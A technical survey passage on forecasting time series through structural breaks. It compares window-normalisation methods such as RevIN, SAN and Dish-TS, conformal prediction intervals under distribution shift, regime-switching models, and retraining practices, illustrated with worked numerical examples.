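Suppose a 20-reading window holds 15 readings at 100 and then five at 20. Its mean is 80 and its standard deviation about 35. The series was never near 80, and if the noise within each regime has a standard deviation of 2, the scale is about 17 times too large. The problem changes as more new readings arrive:

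| Readings since the break | Window mean | Standard deviation | Current level after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17.4 | −4.36 |
| 5 | 80 | 34.6 | −1.73 |
| 10 | 60 | 40.0 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 40 | 34.6 | −0.58 |
| 19 | 24 | 17.4 | −0.23 |

A network that outputs values near zero, which is sensible for a calm window, forecasts about 80 after five new readings. If it also outputs a spread of 1, the forecast has a standard deviation of 35. To forecast 20, it has to output −1.73. The values in the last column don't depend on the size of the drop, so a network can learn one rule from breaks of all sizes. Like DeepAR, the network needs enough windows that straddle a break to learn that rule.

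The choice of training loss affects how much a forecaster learns from resets. A forecast of 80 when the reading is 20 has a squared error of 3,600, which is 900 times that of an ordinary miss of 2. If the input window contains the reset, σ is large, and the same forecast has a squared error of 3 on rescaled values, only three times that of an ordinary miss in a calm window. Berthelier and colleagues found that computing the loss on rescaled values generally improved accuracy, but on a series with many resets it would train the model less strongly to recover from them. A reset in the horizon still counts fully in the loss, because the input window before it is calm and σ is small.

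*Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (2022) uses a simpler rescaling in a linear forecaster called NLinear. NLinear subtracts the last value of the input window from every reading and adds it back to the forecast, which makes the last value its baseline, as in a random-walk forecast. In the 20-reading window, the last value is 20 as soon as the break has happened, so an output of zero from the linear layer gives a forecast of 20.

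Like the random-walk forecast, NLinear carries the last reading's noise into its predictions. If a sensor glitch turns the last reading from 20 into 60 and the linear layer outputs zero, the forecast is 40 too high at every step. The same glitch would move the mean of a 20-reading window by only 2.

For a linear network the difference is smaller than it looks. If the weights w_i add up to W and the network has no constant term, the two forecasts are

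$$\hat y_{\text{RevIN}} = \sum_i w_i x_i + (1-W)\,\mu, \qquad \hat y_{\text{last}} = \sum_i w_i x_i + (1-W)\,x_L$$

The standard deviation cancels, so with a weight of 0.8 on the last reading and none on the others, RevIN forecasts 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 80 = 32, while last-value subtraction forecasts 20. But in both formulas the readings' total weights add up to 1, and training can reach any such set of weights under either method, so the two networks would make the same forecasts if trained to completion on the same squared error. If most training windows come from a calm series that returns to its mean, both will learn to forecast about 32, even though last-value subtraction re-centres the input on 20 at once.

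*Noise or Signal?* (Fu and Yang, 2025) replaced the mean with the median and the standard deviation with a scaled median distance from the median, to reduce the influence of outliers. In the 20-reading window, the median stays close to 100 and the scale close to 3. These values describe the old regime, so the current readings enter the network at almost −30. The median jumps to the new level only when more than half of the window comes from the new regime, so the protection against outliers delays the response to a break.

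Fu and Yang tested the five options with DLinear, a linear forecaster that splits each series into a trend and a remainder. The median version had the best average rank. In forecasts of electricity use 96 hours ahead, the squared error was 104.0 with RevIN, 13.3 without window normalisation and 12.9 with the median.

These electricity figures are hard to trust, because other researchers report an error of about 0.14 for DLinear at the same horizon. Fu and Yang's diagnostics suggest that many electricity windows are almost constant, which makes their scale tiny and the rescaled values very large. Berthelier and colleagues traced such windows to missing values recorded as zeros and removed them. RevIN may therefore fail here because of missing data.

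### Level as a warning sign

Normalising also removes information that can help predict a break. In the toy filter series, six of the eight input windows climb by 2 at each step. RevIN turns all six into −1.22, 0, 1.22, so even a very flexible network must predict the same change for all of them. The windows (20, 22, 24) and (28, 30, 32) become identical, although only the second comes just before a filter replacement.

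Berthelier and colleagues give a similar example, a signal that rises until it reaches a ceiling. Two windows can have the same shape at different heights, and the lower one continues to climb while the higher one flattens out.

*Non-stationary Transformers* (2022) calls this loss over-stationarization and returns the missing information to the attention step, in which a transformer scores how relevant each time is to each other time. The method rescales the input as RevIN does, without α and β, but adjusts the attention scores:

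$$\text{Softmax}\!\left(\frac{\tau\, Q'K'^{\top} + \mathbf{1}\Delta^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V'$$

Q′, K′ and V′ are the usual attention matrices, computed from the rescaled window, and d is their width. One small network computes τ from the window and its standard deviation, and another computes Δ from the window and its mean. The two filter windows can then produce different attention and forecasts.

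In the paper's own ablation, the method lowered the squared error from 0.569 with RevIN to 0.461 on daily exchange rates, and from 0.461 to 0.306 on ETTm2, which records load and oil temperature from an electrical transformer. Other researchers tested it on two newer networks and found almost no difference from RevIN on either dataset. The method also computes its mean and standard deviation from the entire input window, so after a break it still includes 80 and 35 in the calculation.

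### Predicting the level of the horizon

RevIN restores the forecast with the input window's statistics, which assumes that the horizon will have the same level and scale. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Dish-TS*, dropped this assumption. Their method uses one pair of coefficients for the input (φ_b, ξ_b) and another for the horizon (φ_h, ξ_h):

$$\hat y = \xi_h\, f\!\left(\frac{x-\varphi_b}{\xi_b}\right) + \varphi_h$$

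In the tested version, each level φ is essentially a learned weighted sum of the input readings, and each scale ξ is the typical distance of those readings from that level. Training adds a penalty when φ_h differs from the horizon's actual mean.

In the 20-reading window, Dish-TS would get the correct level, φ_h = 20, if its weights were concentrated on the last five readings. But its scale would then be the typical distance of all 20 readings from that level, which is 69, twice RevIN's value. An output error of 0.05 would become a forecast error of 3.5. The weights are also the same for every window after training, so they have to compromise between the short average that works after a break and the longer, less noisy average that suits calm periods.

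Fan and colleagues reported that Dish-TS had squared errors 7.7% to 36.3% lower than RevIN's when both methods used Autoformer, a transformer designed for forecasting. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Normalization for Non-stationary Time Series Forecasting*, found that Dish-TS did worse than RevIN with the same network on all nine of their datasets, although the gap was small on some. Fan and colleagues trained on raw data, whereas Liu and colleagues first standardised each dataset, so it is hard to say how much of either result reflects the method itself.

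Liu and colleagues proposed slicing adaptive normalisation (SAN), which rescales short slices of the window separately. With slices of five readings, the 20-reading window has slice means of 100, 100, 100 and 20, and each slice has its own small standard deviation, so the step disappears from the rescaled input. A break in the middle of a slice distorts only that slice.

A separate small network then predicts the mean and standard deviation of each future slice. For the means, it uses

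$$\hat\mu = W_1 \cdot \text{MLP}(\mu - \rho,\; \bar x - \rho) + W_2\,\rho$$

where μ holds the slice means, ρ is the mean of the entire window, x̄ is the rescaled input and MLP is a small feed-forward network. W_1 and W_2 are learned weights that start at 1. Training first fits this network until it converges, then freezes it while the main forecaster trains. In the example, the starting point is ρ = 80, and the small network has to learn a correction of −60. SAN has therefore moved the problem of recognising a break from the main forecaster to a smaller network that trains only on that task.

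The table compares average squared errors with Autoformer. ETTh2 is the hourly version of the ETTm2 data.

| Dataset | SAN | RevIN | Non-stationary Transformers | Dish-TS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | 0.297 | 0.495 | 0.494 | 1.008 |
| ETTh2 | 0.411 | 0.489 | 0.465 | 1.175 |
| Electricity use | 0.204 | 0.219 | 0.213 | 0.231 |
| Road traffic | 0.594 | 0.666 | 0.664 | 0.677 |
| Weather | 0.305 | 0.290 | 0.290 | 0.433 |

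SAN performed best on every dataset except weather, where Liu and colleagues suggest that it may have removed too much information. The gains also depended on the forecaster. With DLinear, SAN cut the error by 21% on ETTh2, but on traffic it was slightly worse than no window normalisation.

Later papers made the rescaling finer. *Inner-Instance Normalization for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) rescales the whole window, then applies a separate shift and scale at each time step. *TimeAPN* (2026) models how the mean and the phase of cycles change over time, and reports lower errors than RevIN, Dish-TS and SAN.

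*NoRIN* points out that RevIN and similar methods cannot change the shape of a window's distribution, because they only shift and stretch its values. After RevIN, the 20-reading window still has a cluster of 15 values and a cluster of five, and its shape differs from that of a calm window as much as before. Slices avoid this only by treating the two clusters separately.

In large models that read a series strictly in time order, rescaling early values with statistics from the whole window would reveal later values during training. Using statistics from only an early stretch avoids this, but *Does Normalization Choice Matter for Causal Large Time-Series Models?* (2026) found that these statistics do not follow the mean after a shift, which leaves a large bias in later values. In the example, the first five readings would give a mean of 100 and a scale of about 2, and the new regime would appear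 at −40 after rescaling.

Despite these alternatives, RevIN had 1,322 citations in March 2026, against 173 for Dish-TS and 142 for SAN, according to a count by Berthelier and colleagues. They also tried a correction of their own, which learns a fixed offset between the rescaled input and the rescaled horizon. It cut the error by 15% on artificial data with such an offset, but didn't work on real data, where the offset varies over time (a reset is an extreme case).

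### Do the benchmarks contain breaks?

Most of these results come from the same few public datasets, which cover electricity use, road traffic, weather and the temperature of electrical transformers. *Beyond Static Positional Encoding* still used them in October 2026. None of them comes with a log of known breaks, so researchers describe their instability with summary statistics. Liu and colleagues report the augmented Dickey–Fuller (ADF) score, from a test of whether a series wanders like a random walk. More negative scores mean less wandering. Fu and Yang ran the PELT algorithm on windows of 336 readings and recorded how often it found a change in the last quarter of a window.

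| Dataset | Sampling interval | ADF score | Share of windows with a late change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 1 hour | −8.44 | 100% |
| Weather | 10 minutes | −26.68 | 88% |
| ETTh1 | 1 hour | −5.91 | 16% |
| ETTm1 | 15 minutes | −14.98 | 90% |
| ETTh2 | 1 hour | −4.13 | 34% |
| ETTm2 | 15 minutes | −5.66 | 81% |
| Exchange rates | 1 day | −1.90 | 72% |

Neither column is a count of breaks. ETTh1 and ETTm1 contain hourly and 15-minute readings from the same electrical transformer over the same two years, yet the share of windows with a change is 16% in ETTh1 and 90% in ETTm1. Taking readings more often can't have caused more breaks. Readings 15 minutes apart are more strongly correlated than readings an hour apart, and autocorrelation and daily cycles both cause false detections. Fu and Yang report changes in 96% of windows for sunspots, which follow a cycle of about 11 years.

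The ADF score can't separate a break from slow drift, because a lasting jump in level can look like drift. It also doesn't match how researchers describe the data. *FreqLite* (2026) calls exchange rates mildly non-stationary and flu-like illness strongly so, but exchange rates are less stationary by ADF score (−1.90, against −5.33 for illness).

Other evidence points mostly to slow drift. *Long-Range Transformers for Dynamic Spatiotemporal Forecasting* (2021) attributes shifts in the benchmarks to long-term trends that start in the training period and continue into the test period, which is always the most recent part of the data. *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* found clear differences between the training and test values in ETTh1, ETTh2 and the illness data, but none in electricity use. NLinear improved on a plain linear model on the first three datasets and did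 about as well on electricity use. Both findings fit a level that has moved between training and testing, which window normalisation handles well.

The benchmarks contain some abrupt changes. Liu and colleagues mention holidays and temperature spikes in electricity use, and show a sample in which the mean rises from 0.75 in the input to 1.5 in the horizon. But holidays recur and their dates are known, so they are a different problem from an unannounced permanent shift. When Berthelier and colleagues removed windows with long constant stretches, they also removed some abrupt switches back to normal readings, which no model can predict.

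Average scores would hide the effect of a break even if the data contained one. The ETTh1 test period lasts four months and gives about 2,800 windows with a 96-hour horizon. With 96 hours of input, one break would fall inside the input of 95 windows, or 3.4%. Suppose the error in those windows is five times the usual error. Halving it would lower the average by about 7%. Papers report similar gains from better handling of ordinary windows, so the average alone wouldn't show which kind of window a method had improved.

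A large measured difference between training and test data doesn't show that a model will forecast poorly. *Severe but Harmless* (2026), a study of traffic forecasters, points out that a distance computed on raw data can depend heavily on the level and scale that the model removes before it forecasts. To test a correction for breaks, researchers would have to score the windows that contain a break separately. That requires either a log of break dates or artificial breaks like those of Sprangers and colleagues.

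## Prediction intervals and switching regimes, from 2021

Window normalisation adjusts the level and scale of a forecast but does not ensure that its prediction intervals are accurate. After a break, 90% intervals can miss far more than 10% of outcomes. Since 2021, some researchers have kept coverage on target by adjusting the intervals after each outcome, depending on whether it fell inside them, without modelling the break. Others have built models with several regimes, each with its own uncertainty, that predict which regime comes next.

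### Intervals from past errors

Conformal prediction uses the past errors of any forecaster to build prediction intervals. The modeller sets aside a calibration set, which is data the forecaster did not train on, and records the size of the error at each reading. With 99 such errors, the 90% interval for the next reading is the forecast plus or minus the 90th smallest error. If the next error is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, the reading falls inside the interval with probability exactly 90%. A poor forecaster gets wide intervals with the same coverage.

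The argument requires the data to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering is equally likely. A break violates this because the errors after it come from a different distribution and always sit at the end. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2, the 90% interval extends 3.3 either side of the forecast. If a break then doubles the standard deviation, the same interval contains only 59% of outcomes.

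The method in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) can give recent errors more weight, and it comes with a limit on the coverage lost. In the notation of *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023), the guarantee is

$$P(\text{next reading inside}) \;\ge\; 1-\alpha-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde w_i\, d_{TV}(Z, Z^i), \qquad \tilde w_i = \frac{w_i}{1+\sum_j w_j}$$

where α is the target share of misses and w_i is the weight of error i. Z is the sequence of calibration readings followed by the next reading, and Z^i is the same sequence with reading i and the next reading swapped. The total variation distance d_TV is 0 if the two sequences have the same distribution and 1 if their distributions don't overlap.

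After a severe break, the distance is 1 for every old error and 0 for every new one, so the possible loss of coverage equals the total weight of the old errors. If weights shrink by 1% per hour, the old errors still make up 78% of the total weight a day after the break and fall below 5% after about 300 hours. The intervals recover sooner. If all the new errors are larger than the old ones, the weighted quantile reaches them after 10 misses, while equal weights on the last 500 errors would require about 50.

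### The adaptive update and its lag

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped the assumption of exchangeability. Their method replaces the fixed target α with a working value a_t, takes the 1 − a_t quantile of past errors as the half-width of the interval, and updates a_t after each outcome:

$$a_{t+1} = a_t + g\,(\alpha - \text{miss}_t)$$

The term miss_t is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and g is the step size. A miss lowers a and widens the next interval. If a falls to zero or below, the interval becomes infinite.

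With a target of 0.1 and g = 0.01, each miss lowers a by 0.009 and each hit raises it by 0.001. Suppose a filter replacement throws a forecaster off so badly that its errors exceed every error in the calibration set. After 11 misses in a row, a has fallen from 0.1 to 0.001. The twelfth takes it to −0.008, which makes the next interval infinite. The operator therefore gets twelve hours of wrong intervals, then one that contains the reading but gives no information.

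Then the method over-corrects. Even if the forecaster has recovered by this point, the intervals stay infinite for nine hours, until a is positive again. Bringing a back to 0.1 takes 108 hits in a row, and the intervals are too wide the whole time. With 12 misses and 108 hits, coverage over the 120 hours is exactly 90%, although the intervals were wrong throughout.

If the forecaster doesn't recover and the calibration set still holds only old errors, the method settles into a cycle of nine infinite intervals followed by one miss, which also gives 90% coverage. Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, discuss Bastani and colleagues' criticism that coverage can be right because errors in opposite directions cancel, rather than because the method has learned the right width.

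Adding new errors to the calibration set breaks the cycle, because the quantile can then be large but finite. Gibbs and Candès used the last 1,250 errors and a step size of 0.005 in their 2021 experiment on stocks. If all errors after a break were larger than any before it, the interval would start to cover them after 19 misses with the update and 126 without it.

A larger step size shortens the lag but makes the intervals less steady in calm periods. The last column shows the standard deviation of a when there is no break and the past errors are representative.

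| Step size g | Misses in a row before an infinite interval | Hits in a row to return to 0.1 | Typical wander of a in calm periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 112 | 1,008 | 0.007 |
| 0.005 | 23 | 207 | 0.015 |
| 0.01 | 12 | 108 | 0.021 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 27 | 0.047 |

The 2022 method runs eight step sizes from 0.001 to 0.128 in parallel instead of choosing one. It averages their values of a, giving more weight to step sizes that have done well recently. At each step it also shares a small part of the total weight equally among all eight, so a step size that has been useless for months can regain influence quickly after a break. Gibbs and Candès tested it on simulated series whose mean jumped by small amounts, then large ones, then small ones again. An earlier method that scored the step sizes on their entire history was slow to raise its step size when the jumps grew, and it never lowered it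 afterwards. The new method followed both changes, but its coverage was slightly worse on series with no shifts.

### Long-run coverage and the hours after a break

Gibbs and Candès proved in 2021 that, whatever process generates the data, the share of misses over T steps differs from the target by at most

$$\frac{\max(a_1,\, 1-a_1) + g}{T g}$$

With a starting value of 0.1 and g = 0.01, this bound is 91/T, so coverage over the 10,200 hours of the shredder record must lie between 89.1% and 90.9%. But the bound doesn't restrict when the misses occur. If the intervals failed for 12 hours after each of the nine filter changes, there would be 108 misses, about 1% of the record, and the target allows 10%. According to *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025), an average guarantee like this is the guarantee that remains when shifts are arbitrary, unknown and possibly abrupt.

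A second theorem in the 2021 paper limits the average squared gap between the true miss rate and the target, based on how much the best value of a moves per step. Suppose each filter change moved the best a from 0.1 to about zero and back. Even with the best step size and the most favourable constants, the theorem would allow a typical gap of 14 percentage points, so it wouldn't rule out intervals that never miss, which have a gap of only 10 points.

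The update rule limits how long a failure can last. Starting from a = 0.1 with g = 0.01, there can be at most 12 misses in a row, because the interval after the twelfth miss is infinite. This limit applies only if each outcome arrives before the next forecast. If the intervals are for 24 hours ahead, the forecaster issues the first infinite interval after seeing 12 misses, but that interval is for a reading 24 hours later. By then, 35 readings in a row can have fallen outside their intervals.

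After a milder break, the interval misses too many outcomes for longer. If the noise doubles and the calibration set keeps its old errors, a takes about 43 hours on average to fall to 0.01. About 13 of the 43 hourly readings in that time fall outside the interval, instead of the expected 4, and at the end the interval still contains only 80% of outcomes.

The experiments don't measure these early hours. Gibbs and Candès predicted the daily volatility of 12 stocks and plotted coverage averaged over 500 days. A method that kept a fixed at 0.1 failed badly for Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method's coverage stayed within the range expected from chance. This is good evidence that the update prevents failures lasting months. But 19 straight misses followed by the 171 hits needed to offset them average 90% coverage and fit inside a 500-day window, so a lag of that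 length would not be visible in the plots.

### Switching models and change-point scores

A method that only reacts must miss before it adjusts. A model with explicit regimes can widen its intervals in advance if it recognises that a change is likely. The usual form is a switching dynamical system, which contains a discrete state z_t that says which of K regimes is active, a continuous hidden state s_t, and the observed reading o_t:

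$$z_t \sim P(\,\cdot \mid z_{t-1}, s_{t-1}), \qquad s_t \sim P(\,\cdot \mid s_{t-1}, z_t), \qquad o_t \sim P(\,\cdot \mid s_t)$$

At each step the system enters its next regime, updates the hidden state by that regime's rules, and produces a reading. For electricity demand, one regime could describe daytime and another nighttime.

The simplest versions choose the next regime from a fixed table of probabilities, so the chance of leaving a regime is the same however long it has lasted. Like the constant hazard in Bayesian online detection, this fits the shredder poorly. All eight gaps between replacements lasted at least 380 hours, which would happen only about 2% of the time if replacements came at random with the same average gap of 800 hours. Later versions let the chance of switching depend on the hidden state, or directly model how long each regime lasts.

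Another option is to leave the forecaster as it is and add a break signal to its inputs. Wood, Roberts and Zohren (2021), in *Slow Momentum with Fast Reversion*, did this for a trading system that follows price trends, which tends to lose money when a trend reverses. At each day they fitted two Gaussian processes to the recent returns of an asset, one with a single covariance function and one that switches from one covariance function to another at some date c. They passed two numbers to an LSTM:

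$$\text{severity} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \text{location} = \frac{c-(t-l)}{l}$$

Here Δ is the improvement in log likelihood from allowing the switch, and l is the number of days in the window. A location near 1 means that the change is recent. In the first quarter of 2020, allowing the switch improved the log likelihood for the S&P 500 by 40, which gives a severity of almost exactly 1. An improvement of 5 gives 0.993, so severity distinguishes weak from strong evidence of a change but hardly distinguishes a large break from a huge one.

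The LSTM learned how to use the two numbers, so nobody had to choose an alarm threshold. Adding them raised the Sharpe ratio, which is return per unit of volatility, by a third over 1995–2020 and by about two thirds over 2015–2020. The window length was the most sensitive design choice, and Wood and colleagues tuned it together with the network. The result suggests that a recurrent network uses a break signal when given one. But the LSTM outputs a market position and was judged on trading returns, so the experiment can't show whether forecasts or intervals would improve.

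### Separate errors for each regime

Sun and Yu (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points*, joined a switching model to the adaptive update. Their method, CPTC, keeps a separate set of past errors and a separate value of a for each state. Each step has four parts:

- The switching model gives every state a probability.
- For each state, the method builds an interval from that state's forecast, past errors and value of a.
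- The method adds states in order of probability until they total at least 90%, and outputs the union of their intervals.
- After the outcome arrives, the method draws one state at random from the predicted probabilities, updates that state's a, and adds the new error to that state's set.

Suppose the interval for a clogging filter is 31 to 37 and the interval just after a replacement is 15 to 25. If the probability of a replacement is 5%, CPTC outputs only 31 to 37. At 20%, it outputs both ranges and leaves out the gap between them. A single normal distribution would spread over the gap and above the upper range, as in the earlier reset example.

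Sun and Yu also define a more exact rule, which keeps each value that lies in the intervals of states whose probabilities total at least 90%. In the 20% case, this rule would return an empty set, because the ranges don't overlap and the likelier one has a probability of only 80%. The two rules gave similar results on the paper's datasets, where such cases were presumably rare, but the union is safer for a series with large resets.

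The coverage guarantee is

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}[\text{miss}_t]-\alpha\right| \le \frac{1}{T}\sum_{z=1}^{K}\frac{1-(1-cg)^{T_z}}{g}\,|\alpha-\alpha_z^*|$$

where T_z is the number of steps that the model assigned to state z, α*_z is the best value of a for that state, and c is a constant. The limit shrinks as T grows, as with the original update. With two states whose best values are 0.05 away from the target and g = 0.01, it is at most 3.3 points after 300 steps.

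Sun and Yu's proof requires each state to have a single best value and the states' long-run frequencies to settle, although they describe the result as free of assumptions about stationarity. A permanent change to a new kind of behaviour breaks both conditions.

Another theorem explains why CPTC should adapt faster. When a switch to state j coincides with a predicted switch, CPTC's excess misses are at most a fraction of the ordinary method's:

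$$\frac{|a_j - \alpha_j^*|}{|a - \alpha_j^*|}$$

In this ratio, a_j is the value that CPTC stored for state j and a is the ordinary method's single value. If a_j is 0.005 from the best value and a is 0.05 from it, the ratio is one tenth. The gain comes entirely from what CPTC learned on earlier visits to state j.

Sun and Yu tested 90% prediction intervals on three simulated and three real datasets. The test periods had 200 steps for the simulated series, 300 for traffic and electricity, and 60 for the dancing-bee data, which Isupova and colleagues had also studied. The table compares CPTC with the 2021 adaptive update.

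| Dataset | Coverage, adaptive update | Coverage, CPTC | Average width, adaptive update | Average width, CPTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, noisy readings | 89.8% | 90.2% | 3.85 | 3.71 |
| Bouncing ball, noisy motion | 89.4% | 90.5% | 2.27 | 1.76 |
| Three-mode system | 89.9% | 95.0% | 6.40 | 2.45 |
| Road traffic | 90.0% | 92.4% | 27.81 | 7.92 |
| Electricity use | 89.8% | 91.2% | 45.74 | 139.75 |
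| Dancing bees | 86.3% | 92.6% | 4.79 | 0.79 |

Sun and Yu treat any coverage below 90% as a failure, so 89.8% fails and 95.0% passes. Each method came closer to 90% on three datasets. The stronger evidence for CPTC is that its intervals were narrower on five datasets, and one-sixth as wide on the bee data. On electricity they were three times as wide, although the widths varied so much between customers that the average means little. These figures cover the whole test period, so they don't show coverage in the steps just after a switch, where CPTC is supposed to help most. Plots of individual series show steadier coverage there, but selected examples are weak evidence.

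Without the correction, the switching model's 90% intervals contained only 17% and 13% of outcomes on the two bouncing-ball datasets and 63% on electricity.

An ablation raises doubts about how much the states contribute. Sun and Yu gave CPTC the true states of the simulated series and then corrupted the labels. With 50% errors, coverage stayed at 90% or slightly above, and the intervals widened by only 9%, 4% and 11% on the three datasets. The ball has two states, up and down, so labels that are wrong half the time are no better than random guesses. With these labels, the widths on the two ball datasets were 3.94 and 2.18, close to the adaptive update's 3.85 and 2.27, so good labels account for most of CPTC's small advantage there. In the three-mode system, however, CPTC's width with half the labels wrong was 2.27, compared with 6.40 for the adaptive update, so something other than accurate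 states must explain most of that gap.

On longer series (4,000 to 10,000 steps), CPTC's coverage was between 90.0% and 90.5%, but two methods that learn patterns in the errors as they go usually gave narrower intervals. On the traffic data, one of these methods gave intervals with an average width of 4.81, compared with 8.55 for CPTC. That method took 8 to 10 hours to produce its intervals in the benchmarks, while CPTC took less than five minutes after the switching model was trained.

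### Regimes of uncertainty

CPTC corrects a forecaster from outside, whereas *DeRegiME* (Wood, Zohren and Roberts, 2026) builds regimes into the forecaster's output distribution. Most of the network is an ordinary encoder that reads the input window and predicts one mean for each future step. Each regime, such as calm or volatile, describes the uncertainty around that mean.

A part of the network called the gate assigns each future step a set of regime weights that add up to 1. It computes fractions v_r between 0 and 1 and takes each weight from what the earlier regimes have left:

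$$\pi_r = v_r \prod_{j<r}(1-v_j)$$

If the first two fractions are 0.7 and 0.5, the first regime gets 0.7, the second gets half of the remaining 0.3, and later regimes share the last 0.15. The model allows up to 16 regimes, and training can leave many of them with almost no weight. The forecast distribution is

$$p(y) = \int q(\delta)\sum_{r} \pi_r\; \text{StudentT}(y;\; \mu+\delta,\; \sigma_r,\; \nu_r)\, d\delta$$

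where μ is the predicted mean and each regime has its own scale σ_r and tail thickness ν_r. A Student-t distribution resembles a normal one but gives extreme values more probability. The correction δ comes from a Gaussian process whose covariance uses the same gate, so two forecast steps share information about errors mainly when the gate puts them in the same regime. Because the gate reads each future step separately, a shock regime can dominate the next few hours while a calmer one dominates the following day.

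Modelling regimes of this kind can improve the forecast distribution without improving the point forecast. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 for 90% of the time and 5 for the rest. A single normal distribution used for all steps has an average log score of 2.03, while a model that knows the current regime scores 1.58 (lower is better). The mean squared error is 3.4 in both cases.

Wood and colleagues tested the model on ten datasets with three different encoders, forecasting 24 steps ahead. The model had a 20.3% better average log score, a 3.0% better CRPS and a 4.7% better squared error than the same encoders with a single Student-t distribution.

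The 20.3% exaggerates the gain. A log score can be close to zero or negative, and a change of units adds a constant to it, so percentage changes in it have no fixed meaning. On the ETTm2 data with one encoder, the score improved from −0.106 to −0.301, a gain of 0.195, or 184%. On flu-like illness with another encoder, it improved from 2.150 to 1.969, a gain of 0.181, or 8%. ETTm2 accounts for about half of the 20.3%, and the average over the other nine datasets is 11.3%. The log score improved by about 0.06 on average, so the model gave the actual outcomes roughly 6% more probability density. It improved in 22 of the 30 combinations of dataset and encoder.

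In the ablations, removing all but one regime reduced performance the most, which supports the design. A network with a mixture of Student-t distributions but no Gaussian process also did clearly worse. The diagnostics show plausible regimes, including a heavy-tailed one that becomes active in flu outbreaks, and an abrupt change in the pound's exchange rate at the start of the eurozone debt crisis. These are chosen examples, and the tests include no separate scores for the windows around breaks.

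The model normalises each window with RevIN, which is a weakness on a filter series because the gate gets no information about how close a reading is to the level at which technicians usually replace the filter.

### Regimes absent from training

CPTC and DeRegiME both benefit when regimes recur, and anticipating a switch also requires some advance sign of it. Sun and Yu list frequent or unpredictable switches as a limitation, because the method needs enough past errors from each state.

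CPTC cannot create a state for a new regime, because the modeller fixes the number of states before training. The switching model has to assign the new readings to old states, whose past errors no longer apply. Keeping a separate value of a for each state can then slow the response. If the model confidently labels the new readings "day" and "night" in turn, each value of a is updated by only half of the misses. With g = 0.01 and errors far outside the old range, an infinite interval could take 24 misses in a row, instead of 12 with a single value. If the modeller had reserved an empty state and the model assigned the new readings to it, the intervals would be infinite until that state had collected nine errors.

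DeRegiME's weights always add up to 1 over the regimes it has learned, so it describes a new regime as a blend of old ones. Its heavy tails limit how much an extreme outcome worsens the log score. If an outcome lies 10 scale units from the mean, the heaviest-tailed distribution the model allows scores 9.1, while a normal distribution scores 50.9 (lower is better). The tails help the intervals much less, since the 90% interval is only 30% wider than a normal one with the same scale. The model can therefore have a good log score but poor coverage after an unfamiliar break.

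The change-point score used in trading compares two models fitted to the current window, so it can signal a break even into a regime that has never occurred. But the LSTM learned its response from past breaks, and that response may not suit the new regime.

DeRegiME's result on the Nasdaq index comes closest to testing unfamiliar conditions. The model trained on data up to 2014, and the test ran from the end of 2017 to 2024, which included the COVID-19 crash and the later rise in interest rates. The log score improved by 1.4% on average, one of the smallest gains among the ten datasets, and the score got worse with one of the three encoders. A sharper test would withhold one mode of Sun and Yu's simulated three-mode system from training, introduce it during the test, and report coverage for the first 10 or 20 steps after it appears.

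## Retraining and online updating, from 2022

Adaptive intervals and switching models rely on what a forecaster learned in training, so they can't adapt it to a new regime. That requires updating its parameters with data from after the break. Some teams retrain on a schedule, others retrain when a detector flags a break, and online learning methods update the parameters after every reading. Earlier updates have less post-break data to use.

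### Weekly retraining

Amazon uses DeepAR to forecast warehouse attendance up to 18 weeks ahead, so that it can plan hiring and shifts. Attendance is the share of scheduled hours that people work. *Resilient Neural Forecasting Systems* (Bohlke-Schneider, Kapoor and Januschowski, 2020), a workshop paper that appeared online in 2022, reports that the team retrains the network every week. Including the latest data cut the error by 3.9%, on a measure that gives larger work shifts more weight.

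Retraining can also change forecasts when the data have barely changed. Training starts from random weights and draws windows at random, so two runs on the same data give different forecasts. If next month's forecast moves, a planner can't tell whether attendance has changed or only the network has. To reduce this variation, the Amazon team averages the parameters of the N best models into one network instead of keeping only the single best model. Over ten runs, this narrowed the gap between the highest and lowest forecasts by 42.2% on average.

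The team can also draw recent training windows more often than old ones, which helps after a shift, although the paper gives no figure for the gain. Suppose the team has two years of weekly data, with a break eight weeks ago. If every window is equally likely to be drawn, about 8% of the training windows end after the break. If the chance of drawing a window halves with every 13 weeks of age, 35% do, but the share of windows more than a year old falls from 50% to 6%, a serious loss for a series as seasonal as attendance. Pesaran and Timmermann analysed this trade-off for regression.

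The system also has to separate breaks from outliers. Each week it compares the new readings with the previous week's forecast. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the system marks the reading as missing and DeepAR fills it in. When one warehouse closed for a week, this filter reduced the mean absolute error of the forecasts from 0.19 to 0.04. A break also produces large differences, and filtering those would stop the network from learning the new level. The system therefore treats a long run of large differences as a break and stops filtering, so staff have to flag long closures by hand.

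Overall, the automatic forecasts had 0.18% lower error than forecasts that staff had adjusted. Bohlke-Schneider and colleagues did not expect this to hold during the COVID-19 pandemic, which had just begun. They thought human experts outperformed automated systems when conditions changed radically.

### Retraining after an alarm

The Dutch bank ING forecasts the processor and memory use of its servers two weeks ahead. It has a separate LightGBM decision-tree model for each series and retrains every model monthly. In *Prepared for the Unknown*, Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues (2025) tested whether the bank could retrain only when the data change. They replayed nine months of hourly data for 16 series from eight machines.

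The FEDD detector summarises a stretch of data with eight features, including its variance, its autocorrelation and how often it changes direction. It compares the features of an eight-week reference window with those of the latest two weeks, and raises an alarm if the smoothed distance between them becomes unusually large. At the end of any week with an alarm, the bank's model is retrained on all the data so far.

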